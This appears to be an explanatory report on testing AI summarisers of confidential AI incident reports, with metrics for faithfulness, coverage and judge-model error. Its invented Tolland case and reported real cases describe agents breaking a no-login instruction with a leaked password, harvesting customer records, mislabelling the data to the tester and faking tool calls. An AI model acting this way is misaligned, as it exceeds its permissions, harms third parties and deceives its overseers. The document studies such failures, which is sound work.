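# Outside evaluation of AI systems that summarise confidential incident reports

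## What are AI summarisers of incident reports, and why test them from outside?

Companies that build AI systems keep records of incidents in which those systems caused harm, nearly caused it, or broke limits their operators had set. These records have become too many and too long for staff to read, so the companies use AI to search them, condense them and look for patterns. A *summariser* is the whole AI system that does this work: the underlying model, the written instructions (prompts) that staff give it, its search steps, and any other AI agents it passes parts of the job to. An AI agent is a model that acts on its own through tools such as a web browser or a command line.

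The *developer* is the company that built the AI involved in the incidents and holds the records. An *evaluator* is a researcher or organisation outside the developer that tests whether the summariser's output is accurate and complete, and whether it keeps secret what should stay secret. Checking a summary normally means comparing it with the original, but the originals are confidential.

### Incidents and the records of them

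Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They used a broad definition that includes both events that caused real-world harm and *near misses*, which could have caused harm but did not. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines incidents more narrowly. Its definition, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), requires actual harm to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. The OECD classes a near miss as a "hazard" instead of an incident.

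In October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a definition of a "control incident". *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in National Law Review, reports that a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and thereby compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition does not mention harm. It also excludes cases where an agent obeys malicious text planted in a web page, because whoever planted the text instructed the agent.

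A developer that asks a summariser for "all incidents this year" will therefore get different answers depending on which meaning of "incident" the prompt uses. The broadest meaning, which covers harm, near harm and broken limits, is closest to what developers were searching for in 2026. In this sense, an *incident report* is the record of one such event and the logs attached to it. The most important log is usually the *transcript*, the full log of one agent run, including the agent's actions, tool results and often its written reasoning.

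### An invented report and a flawed summary

The report below is fictitious, including the company and figures in it, but several of its elements resemble real cases. For instance, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that used access keys other people had accidentally left on a public code site.

> 1. On 3 March an agent under test was told to compile freight prices from public websites without logging in to any site.
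> 2. The price page of one carrier, Tolland Freight, returned an error.
> 3. The agent searched a public code site, found a password that a Tolland employee had left there, and logged in to Tolland's booking system.
> 4. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the login was "probably not allowed" but that the task needed the prices.
> 5. It downloaded 412 booking records by changing the booking number in the web address, and 38 of them held customers' names and phone numbers.
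> 6. It described the download as "public price data" in its final message to the tester.
> 7. An automatic monitor flagged the login after eleven minutes, but nobody read the alert until 28 April.
> 8. Investigators believe that no data left the test environment, though four minutes of the log are missing.
> 9. Tolland cancelled the password on 2 May, but its system still shows other customers' bookings to any user who changes the booking number.
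> 10. Investigators rated the incident 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is the worst, and named two causes: open internet access in the test environment and an alert queue that no one had the job of reading.

An AI summary of it might run as follows.

> On 3 March an agent researching freight prices got an error on Tolland Freight's website and took the prices from the company's booking system instead, using a password it had found online. It downloaded 38 booking records of public price data. A monitor flagged the login within eleven minutes, and the developer dealt with it promptly. No data left the test environment. The incident happened because the test environment had open internet access. Tolland's system still shows other customers' bookings to any user who changes the booking number in the web address. The incident's severity is 3 of 4.

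Much of this is true, and it reads smoothly. But the agent downloaded 412 records, not 38. The 38 are the records with personal details, which the summary doesn't mention. Nobody read the alert for eight weeks, so "promptly" is false. The investigators qualified their belief about the data because of the gap in the log, but the summary states it as fact. It also omits one of the two causes.

The summary handles the agent's conduct worse. It omits that the agent had been instructed not to log in and had noticed that the login was probably forbidden. It also repeats the agent's false description of the data as if it were correct. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study by the non-profit research organisation METR of how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face, records a similar fault in a real case. An AI analyst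 wrote up an agent's use of stolen credentials and a misleading label without making clear that the agent had acted deceptively.

The sentence about the booking number is accurate, but it is the most dangerous one in the summary because it gives any reader a working method for attacking a named company.

### What a summariser does

Before the Tolland run can be summarised, somebody has to find it among all the runs in which nothing happened. Usually, a filter that needs little computing power looks for signs such as web addresses, and a model then reads only the runs it flags, so later steps can't recover a run that the filter misses. In one search in 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filtered about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, or roughly one in fifty.

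Once the summariser has the right record, it has to select what to keep. A security engineer needs the booking-number flaw, while a regulator may care more about the eight weeks. A summary that is good for one reader can therefore be poor for another, so the prompt has to specify the reader.

Extracting causes from a report takes more judgement than shortening it. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups: system factors, such as training data or the code around the model; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information available; and cognitive errors, where the agent overlooks or misreads something. One incident can involve all three, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. Even the developer may not know the cause. When an update in April 2025 made one of OpenAI's models flatter its users, OpenAI could only hypothesise that several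 changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined badly. A summariser that reports a single definite cause for such a case sounds more certain than its source.

Severity ratings determine which cases people look at first. The US agencies' guidance recommends severity scoring as part of preparing for incidents. If a summariser scores the Tolland case 1 instead of 3, everyone who needs to see the case could miss it.

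A summariser may also have to group many reports and count them. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that near misses are valuable because a group of them can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals what failed once. Such counts depend on the categories used. METR, for example, merged two categories of agent activity in one chart because its AI classifier could not reliably tell them apart.

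When there is enough material, the system summarises summaries. One agent condenses each transcript, another condenses the results, and a person reads the top layer. Losses accumulate with each layer, so if each has a 90% chance of keeping a given fact, independently of the others, the fact survives three layers about 73% of the time. An error such as "38 records" is more likely to survive than a true but awkward detail, because nothing in the upper layers contradicts it.

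### Why people depend on these systems

The volume of incident reports leaves little choice but to use AI to summarise them. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, and that many of these were not yet public. The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents were not known to have done real-world harm. The figure is better understood as the amount of material someone must sort than as a count of accidents.

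There are many incidents because developers run their models so often. Mills put the number of test runs at hundreds of thousands or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour yields thousands of cases. The raw logs of these runs are larger still. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "petabytes of agent activity logs", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes a description of the company's review as spanning "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

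A single record can also be too long for a person to read in practice. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in METR's investigation were very long, often many millions of tokens, the units in which language models process text. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word, so such a transcript can run to millions of words. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 67 hours to read one million words. Reading ten thousand transcripts of one million words each would take one person more than 300 working years. METR's staff had six days on OpenAI's premises and judged that they could not have done a similar investigation in that time without AI.

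### Why the reports are confidential

Some of the secrecy protects the developer's business, because transcripts can show how a company trains and runs models it has not released. OpenAI allowed METR to publish at most thirty verbatim snippets of its agents' reasoning.

Other parts of a report concern people who never agreed to appear in it. According to Mills, OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. A full record of that leak would have to contain the images or point to them. Outside organisations may also want to stay unnamed. When Anthropic disclosed further incidents in October 2026, it named none of the outside bodies involved, at the request of some of them, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

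Security holes are a separate matter, because publishing them can cause the next incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent found a way to make an Australian government server carry out instructions without an account or password. According to Information Age, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and the agency's staff began to validate the flaw four days later. Publishing the report in the meantime would have revealed the method. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI's disclosure procedure allows it to delay releasing details because of security, legal and responsible-disclosure duties. Responsible disclosure means telling the owner of a flawed system first and allowing time to fix it.

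A candid report can also expose a company to legal liability, because it may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that these details are as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a recurrence.

Some of these grounds justify refusing an evaluator's request better than others. A developer can choose to disclose its own trade secrets, but it can't waive its users' privacy. A security hole stops being sensitive once the owner has fixed it everywhere, while a customer's phone number stays private. Fear of lawsuits is the hardest ground to accept at face value, because it gives the developer a motive to withhold the passages that outsiders most need.

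### Why the developer's own assurance may not suffice

Developers have made mistakes about their own records without any sign of bad faith. Anthropic's first AI-assisted search missed an incident, which the company found only while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic also later regretted relying on Claude's stated beliefs to explain what had happened. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated "critical" until months afterwards.

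Companies may leave out incidents from self-interest as well as by mistake. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that the company had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public while telling investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the allegation, and unfinished investigations might account for part of the gap. Still, an outsider who sees only the public cases cannot tell whether others are missing because investigations are unfinished or because leaving them out suited the company.

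The choice of summariser may also create a kind of conflict of interest. A developer will naturally use its own models to read its incident reports, and these may be closely related to the models that misbehaved. METR's analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack under investigation.

Outside tests don't replace internal work. The developer's staff know the systems best, and Anthropic itself found and published the errors just described. Outsiders also depend on the developer to give them the right data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposes that independent researchers lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth.

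### What an evaluator may or may not see

A developer can grant or refuse an evaluator access to the reports, the summariser and the outputs separately. Access to the *reports* means being able to read them, with their transcripts. Access to the *summariser* means being able to run it on texts the evaluator chooses and, ideally, to inspect its prompts and search steps. The *outputs* are the summaries, ratings and groupings that the summariser has already produced from the real reports.

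| Reports | Summariser | Outputs | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Check the real summaries against their sources, then rerun the system to find out why errors arise |
| Yes | No | Yes | Find errors and omissions in the real summaries, but not test their causes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Produce and check fresh summaries of real reports, without knowing whether staff relied on similar ones |
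| Yes | No | No | Write down what a correct summary should contain, for a later comparison |
| No | Yes | Yes | Test the system on invented or public reports and look for similar habits in the real summaries |
| No | Yes | No | Test the system on invented or public reports only |
| No | No | Yes | Look for contradictions, clashes with public facts and leaked secrets |

The Tolland summary illustrates the bottom row. An evaluator with only this summary could object to the exposed security hole, but could not discover the other 374 records or the eight weeks of delay. An evaluator with only the summariser could feed it the invented report and catch all these faults, but would still not know how often they occur with real reports, which are far longer and messier.

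Real arrangements do not yet fit the table neatly. METR read OpenAI's transcripts but analysed them with AI agents under its own direction, and its review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, depending on the evaluation. Apollo Research will also see flagged behaviours and records of interventions, which are similar to incident reports. The four assignments cover the models' alignment, the safeguards around them and OpenAI's own alignment tests, but not how well OpenAI's AI summarises incidents.

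## What makes a summary of an incident report good or bad, and how is it scored?

Before an evaluator can test a summariser, someone has to define what counts as a mistake. People read a summary of an incident report to decide things like whether to keep a model running, whom to warn or what to repair first. A mistake matters only if it could change such a decision. The flawed summary of the invented Tolland Freight report contains five kinds of mistakes that could.

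### The errors that matter

An *omission* is a missing fact that the reader needed. The Tolland summary leaves out the instruction not to log in to any site, so the agent seems to have found a resourceful way round a broken web page when it actually broke a rule. Omissions are hard to notice because every remaining sentence can be true.

A *fabrication* is a statement that the source does not support, such as the Tolland summary's claims that the response was prompt and that 38 records were downloaded. Presenting a tentative statement as certain is also fabrication, and the summary does this with the investigators' belief about the data. People do it too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports it in clinicians' consultation notes, where "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

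A *wrong cause* leads to the wrong repair. The Tolland summary names open internet access as the only cause. A developer acting on it would restrict the access and leave the alert queue without an owner, so the next alert could also wait eight weeks. Causes are harder to score than dates or numbers because they depend on the investigators' judgement.

*Softened severity* can occur even when a summary gives the right severity rating. The Tolland summary correctly gives 3 of 4, but describes a small download, a quick response and no leak. A reader who relies on that description will treat the case as a 1 or a 2. Raters therefore need to check the description as well as the number.

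The fifth error is *uncritical acceptance* of the account given by the AI under investigation. The label "public price data" in the Tolland summary is an example. The risk is particularly high with transcripts, because much of the text is the agent's own words. METR found that its analysis model "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent". When a second analysis agent reviewed the write-up of the stolen credentials, it suggested that the first had overstated the concern because other agents on the message board had approved the action, even though those agents were taking part in the same attack.

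A fault can be of several kinds. For example, the false label "public price data" is unsupported, comes from the agent, and makes the incident look milder. None of the measures below would penalise the sentence that exposes the flaw in Tolland's booking system, so leaks need a separate test.

### From a report to a list of checks

A developer learns little about what to fix from a single overall mark for a summary, and raters struggle to give such marks consistently. Evaluators usually break the summary and the incident report into small pieces and compare the pieces.

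1. The evaluator specifies who will read the summary and what they will use it for.
2. At least two experts read the source separately and write down its *key facts*, the statements that a correct summary must contain. They mark the critical ones and settle their differences before anyone sees the summary.
3. A person or a model splits the summary into claims, each of which can be true or false on its own.
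4. Raters look up each claim in the source and mark it as supported or unsupported.
5. Raters go through the key facts and mark whether the summary contains each one.
6. A second rater independently repeats a sample of these checks, so that the evaluator can measure how far the results depend on who did the rating.

The order of the second step matters because an expert who has already read a fluent summary may assume its selection of facts is the natural one and overlook what it left out.

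*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines a key fact as a succinct statement of one essential unit of information, with at most two or three entities. By that rule, the fifth line of the Tolland report contains three key facts: the agent downloaded 412 records, it did so by changing the number in the web address, and 38 of the records held personal details. The paper also uses different categories of key fact for each type of document, because a summary of a meeting should cover different information from a summary of a medical paper. For incident reports, suitable categories might be the agent's instructions, its actions, the data affected, how staff detected the incident, how they responded, the causes, and anything the investigators could not establish.

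An existing summary written by the developer's staff may be too inaccurate to use as the answer key, even though using it would save the experts' time. In medicine, Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. If those notes had been the answer key, a summariser would have lost marks for getting these points right.

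AI can help draft the list, though. Fox and colleagues had models extract facts from consultations that people had written for the purpose, and the models recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the writers' own lists. The models' lists were longer, so someone still has to decide which facts are essential. The result may also not hold for agent transcripts of several million tokens, which are far longer than a consultation.

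Splitting the summary into claims before scoring it is worth the effort. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which scores agreed better with human judgement when raters or models assessed each claim separately. The Tolland summary splits into about twelve claims. Six are plainly supported: the agent was researching freight prices on 3 March, it got an error on Tolland's site, it used a password found online, a monitor flagged the login within eleven minutes, the booking system still exposes other customers' bookings, and the severity is 3 of 4. Four are plainly unsupported: the agent downloaded 38 records, they were public price data, the developer responded promptly, and no data left the test environment.

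The remaining two claims are arguable. One is that the agent took "the prices" from the booking system. The report mentions only booking records and doesn't establish that the agent found any prices. The other is that open internet access was the reason for the incident, which the report names as one of two causes. Depending on how strict the rater is, between 6 and 8 of the 12 claims count as supported. The evaluator needs written rules for such cases before scoring starts.

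A claim in the summary should count as supported only if the support comes from the agent's recorded actions and the tool results. A claim that rests only on the agent's word should pass only if the summary attributes it to the agent. Without this rule, a rater who searches the Tolland report for "public price data" will find the phrase in line 6 and might mark the claim as supported, even if the only source is the agent's own statement. The risk is greater with a raw transcript. Even the recorded actions are not always reliable. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained tool calls that the agents had faked, although all the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot.

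### The measures and a worked case

*Faithfulness* is the share of the summary's claims that the source supports. *Coverage* is the share of the source's key facts that the summary contains. For example, a longer invented report has 12 key facts, 3 of which experts have marked as critical. A summary of it makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and contains 9 of the key facts, including 2 of the critical ones.

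| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | supported claims ÷ all claims = 9 ÷ 10 | 0.90 |
| Coverage | key facts in the summary ÷ all key facts = 9 ÷ 12 | 0.75 |
| Critical coverage | critical facts in the summary ÷ all critical facts = 2 ÷ 3 | 0.67 |
| Severity-weighted coverage | (5 × 2 + 1 × 7) ÷ (5 × 3 + 1 × 9) = 17 ÷ 24 | 0.71 |

The last row shows severity-weighted coverage, which counts each critical fact five times and each ordinary fact once. It is the sum of the weights of the facts in the summary, divided by the sum of the weights of all the key facts. Here it differs little from plain coverage, but the difference can be large. A summary with all 3 critical facts and 6 ordinary ones would score 21 ÷ 24, or 0.88, while one with the 9 ordinary facts and no critical ones would score 9 ÷ 24, or 0.38, although both have plain coverage of 0.75. The factor of five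 is arbitrary, so the evaluator should fix it in advance and publish critical coverage next to the weighted figure.

A summary needs to be scored on both faithfulness and coverage, because a bad summary can do perfectly on either one. A single true sentence is perfectly faithful but leaves out most of the report, and a copy of the whole report has perfect coverage but summarises nothing. Min and colleagues add a third measure, conciseness, to penalise padding. In their English tests, three commercial models averaged 87% on faithfulness but only about 52% on completeness, their term for coverage, so judging by faithfulness alone would have made the summaries seem much better than they were.

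The rule for deciding whether a fact is present can also change the score. Rickman, in *Evaluating LLM summarisation in high-risk, public-sector contexts*, tested how well several smaller commercial models kept fixed facts from court documents. In terrorism cases, the models kept 84% of the facts when the software required an exact match, and 74% when it required a threshold level of similarity in meaning. In shoplifting cases, the figure was 93% under both rules. Two evaluators using different rules can therefore report different coverage for the same summariser, even if both calculate correctly.

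### Agreement between raters

If two raters cannot agree whether a claim is supported, the resulting score reflects the choice of rater as much as the summary. The simplest check is the share of items on which they agree, but that share can be high by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept to their usual proportion of "yes" and "no" answers but gave them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

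Suppose two raters check 100 claims and each marks 5 as unsupported, but only 1 claim is on both lists. They agree on that claim and on the 91 that both passed, so observed agreement is 92%. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. The raters agree on almost every claim but rarely on which ones are unsupported. Serious errors should be rare in incident summaries, so raw agreement will often overstate how well raters agree about errors.

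Severity is especially prone to disagreement. Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of details in medical consultations, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.18. With a written rubric that defined each grade, two models reached 0.66. The two runs used different pairs of models and partly different items, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement. But when a clinician with no part in the study applied the same rubric to 12 findings, 9 grades matched exactly and the other 3 were one grade away. An evaluator who weights facts by severity should write such a rubric first, because otherwise the weights are close to arbitrary.

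Min and colleagues measured agreement among three human annotators using Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that can handle more than two raters. Alpha was 0.58 for whether a summary's sentences were faithful and 0.79 for whether a key fact was present. The annotators saw AI-written arguments or suggestions for both tasks, which may have made their answers more similar. Still, people seem to find it easier to check whether a summary contains listed facts than to judge whether a sentence is faithful to a long document.

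### Why word overlap is not enough

Older automatic scores compare a summary with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE, the best known, counts the words or short word sequences that the two share. It gives every word the same importance, which is a weakness when scoring summaries of incident reports.

A score based on shared single words can rank a false summary above a correct one. Suppose the reference sentence is "The agent downloaded 412 booking records". The false sentence "The agent downloaded 38 booking records" shares five of its six words with the reference and scores 0.83. The correct sentence "It copied 412 reservations" shares only the number and scores 0.20.

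The same thing happens with real data. *Summarizing FAERS Narratives with Generative AI*, a 2024 poster by staff and contractors of the FDA, the US drug regulator, tested AI summaries of reports about side effects of medicines. These reports are among the closest public equivalents to AI incident reports. One patient had gone to an emergency department after an injection, but the summary by Gemma 2B, a small model, said he had been admitted to hospital, a more serious outcome. The summary scored 0.54 on ROUGE, well above the model's average of 0.23. It also scored 0.94 on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words instead of their spelling and is meant to penalise paraphrase less. Being admitted and being seen in an emergency department are close in meaning, so the error barely lowers a similarity score.

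The FDA team tried two other automatic checks. The first measured the model's confidence in each word it produced, on the theory that confidence would be lower in invented passages, but the team found no useful pattern. The second used software to extract names, drugs and events from the report and the summary and compare them. This gave more insight, but the software missed some key events and outcomes. The team concluded that evaluation by hand was still necessary.

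### Judge models

Checking thousands of summaries by hand is impractical, so evaluators commonly use a *judge model*, an AI model that scores another model's output. The evaluator gives it the source and a claim, and asks whether the source supports the claim.

Judge models differ in how often they agree with people. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The best, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection of texts. The weakest, the small Llama 3.1 8B, disagreed on up to 29%. If a summariser makes errors in 5% of its sentences, even Qwen3-32B is wrong more often than the summariser.

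The averages do not show that the judges were much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered statements. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes that were identical except for an error in one of them, then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give 0.50. Across eight ways of setting up the judge, the result was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered statements, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

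Fox and colleagues suggest that the open-ended question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. Rewording the instructions, taking votes and automatically optimising the prompt changed how often the model judges flagged a note, but did not make them better at telling complete notes from incomplete ones. Having the model first list the facts in the source and then check each against the note did help. One version of this method caught 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones, while another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both did better than guessing but still missed most omissions.

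People may not have the same trouble noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as objective mistakes. For incident reports, this supports dividing the work as in the scoring steps above, where experts choose the key facts and the judge model only checks whether the summary includes each one.

*OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) takes another approach, training a detector on summaries that clinicians wrote before AI came into wide use. The detector learns which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians tend to carry over into a summary, and flags those that an AI summary lacks. In a blinded review of 25 hospital admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary among its suggestions, against 3.3 for a full system built on a language model. A developer could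 copy this only if it had a stock of incident summaries written by people. The detector would also learn to ignore whatever those people habitually left out, which is a problem if the developer had reasons to play some facts down.

### Do judges favour their own output?

A developer that writes summaries with its own model may well score them with the same model or a close relative. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether this skews the scores. The judge models checked answers against yes-or-no criteria, much as a rater checks for key facts, and on two of the three test sets a program could verify the right verdict. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if they had written it themselves. On coding tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, but 97%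 of its verdicts there were correct, so the ratio reflects a small number of mistakes.

On the third set, medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. Not all models showed it, and the two Llama 4 models graded their own answers more harshly than other models' answers. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

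Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, dispute much of the earlier evidence that models favour their own work when judging. A model tends to be bad at both answering and judging hard questions, so it may choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. To separate this from real self-preference, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and asked the judge to choose again. On average, difficulty judging hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. With this control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no preference for their own summaries of news articles. A clear preference remained in some other cases, such as among the larger Qwen 2.5 models on a test of general knowledge.

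The two studies used different tasks, and Pombal and colleagues also controlled for item difficulty and judge quality, so neither result refutes the other. Together they suggest that an evaluator should be more concerned with whether the judge is competent at the task than with who developed it. Using a judge from another developer still removes one source of doubt, but it may mean sending confidential reports to a competitor. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this because it can run on the developer's own machines.

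The models in both studies are much weaker than the best models of December 2026, and newer judges may do better or worse. An evaluator can measure any judge's error rate on a sample that people have also checked.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge that looks for errors. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real errors that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound claims that it passes. The judge's flags then come from two sources:

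observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of a summariser's claims as wrong, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true error rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or about 9.3%. Among 1,000 claims, about 93 are wrong, and the judge flags about 75 of them. It also flags 5% of the 907 sound claims, or about 45, so more than a third of its 120 flags are mistaken.

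Since nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly, the corrected figure has a margin of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its variance. With *p* for the observed rate, *t* for the corrected rate, *n* for the number of claims the judge scored, and *a* and *b* for the numbers of wrong and sound claims that people labelled, it is approximately:

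variance = [*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *t*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ *a* + (1 − *t*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ *b*] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

If the judge scored 1,000 claims and people labelled 100 wrong and 100 sound ones, the 95% interval around 9.3% runs from about 3% to 15%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity. Labelling 400 sound claims instead of 100 would narrow the interval to roughly 5% to 13%, but labelling more wrong ones would change it little. Lee and colleagues propose running a small pilot to find out which kind of label narrows the interval more, then collecting more of that kind.

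People must also label claims that the judge passed. AI Verify Foundation's *Clinical Study Report Authoring* describes a pilot in which Resaro, an outside testing company, checked a drug maker's AI system for writing reports on clinical trials. A judge model scored the text, and human reviewers then examined the items it had flagged. They found the judge generally reliable. But reviewing flagged items shows only how many flags are false, not how many errors the judge missed, so it gives no estimate of sensitivity. Resaro also lacked the original inputs and had to reconstruct them from the finished report, so any facts the AI had left out of the report were also missing from the reconstruction.

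The correction works badly with weak judges. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that guesses and 0.75 for the judge in the example. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that corrected estimates become unstable as this denominator shrinks. For the two omission-finding methods of Fox and colleagues, it is about 0.22 and 0.31. Even at 0.31, the margin of error would be more than twice as wide as in the example, other things being equal. An evaluator can therefore correct a judge's count of false claims with some confidence, but a corrected count of omissions would be nearly useless unless the judge worked from a fixed list of key facts and did much better.

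A harder problem with confidential reports is getting a labelled sample. An outsider who cannot read the real reports might measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on public or invented ones, then apply the correction to the real ones. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the two sets differ in how many errors they contain, provided the judge recognises errors equally well in both. Fiedler's results give reason to doubt that this condition holds. On biology questions from a standard test, the correction's denominator for one judge was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In the same study, using one model's calibration for both made the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence.

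If the specificity of the judge in the example were 0.90 instead of 0.95 on long, messy real reports, the same 12% flag rate would mean a true error rate of 2.9%, less than a third of the first estimate. Someone with access to the real reports should therefore label at least a small sample of them. An evaluator comparing two summarisers should calibrate the judge on each separately.

### The test of use

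All these measures treat a summary as a set of separate statements. A developer's staff or a regulator will read it as a whole and then act, so the most direct test is whether a reader of the summary reaches the same decision as a reader of the report.

To run it, an evaluator would randomly split qualified people into two groups. One group reads the full report, the other reads only the summary, and both answer the same questions. In the Tolland case, they might be asked how severe the incident is, whether anyone outside the company needs to know about it, and what to fix first. Readers of the report would probably recommend warning the 38 customers whose details the agent had downloaded and appointing someone to read the alerts. Readers of the summary would recommend neither, because they wouldn't know that customer details were involved or that nobody had read the alert.

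Two people who read the same full report will sometimes make different decisions, so the evaluator has to measure how often they agree first. If pairs of report readers make the same decision 85% of the time, and a report reader and a summary reader do so 70% of the time, the summary lowers agreement by about 15 percentage points. If summary readers consistently rate incidents as less severe than report readers do, that is evidence that the summaries understate severity, even when each claim passes its check.

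This design is a proposal for incident reports, not an established measure. The FDA poster comes close to it by noting that the invented hospital admission changes how severe the case is, but its team did not test what readers would have done. The design also needs more expert time than any of the scores above. When the source is a raw transcript of several million words, nobody can read it all to provide the comparison, so the evaluator has to use the investigators' written report, including any errors in it. It makes sense to focus on cases near a threshold, such as those between a 2 and a 3 on the severity scale, because almost any summary will lead to the right decision on an obvious case.

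## How well do AI systems read incident reports in published studies?

No published study has had an AI system summarise an AI developer's incident reports and checked the summaries against key facts that experts chose beforehand. The nearest studies use reports from hospitals, shipping and corporate security, where staff also produce more reports than anyone can read and keep many of them confidential. In most of these studies, a model sorted reports into categories or picked out facts. Only a few had a model write summaries, and Google ran the fullest of these tests.

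### Summaries of security incidents

When Google's security analysts finish an investigation, they write a short summary for auditors, lawyers and the people affected. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, tested whether a model could write these summaries. They chose 50 closed cases from 2022 and 2023, ten each of five kinds: break-ins to cloud computers, malware, phishing, exposed credentials, and computers hijacked to mine cryptocurrency. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models at the time, summarised each case from its investigation log. Fifteen analysts then read the logs and chose between the model's summary and the one a colleague had originally written.

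The analysts preferred the colleague's summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. In 35% they mentioned that the model had left out important details, and in 42% that it had got something wrong. Some errors were small, such as giving an incident's internal code name as the name of the malware. Others changed the account of what happened. In one case the model guessed how a key had leaked, and in another it incorrectly wrote that a team was working with the manufacturer.

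These percentages are not error rates for the 50 summaries, because each summary appeared in about four comparisons. They also count only the faults analysts happened to mention when explaining their choice, and the median analyst spent less than three and a half minutes on a case. Nobody checked every claim against the log, so the share of summaries with a fault may well be higher.

The human summaries also left out relevant details. Analysts questioned the accuracy of the human summary in only 4% of comparisons, but in 41% they credited the model's summary with including such details, many of which the human summary lacked.

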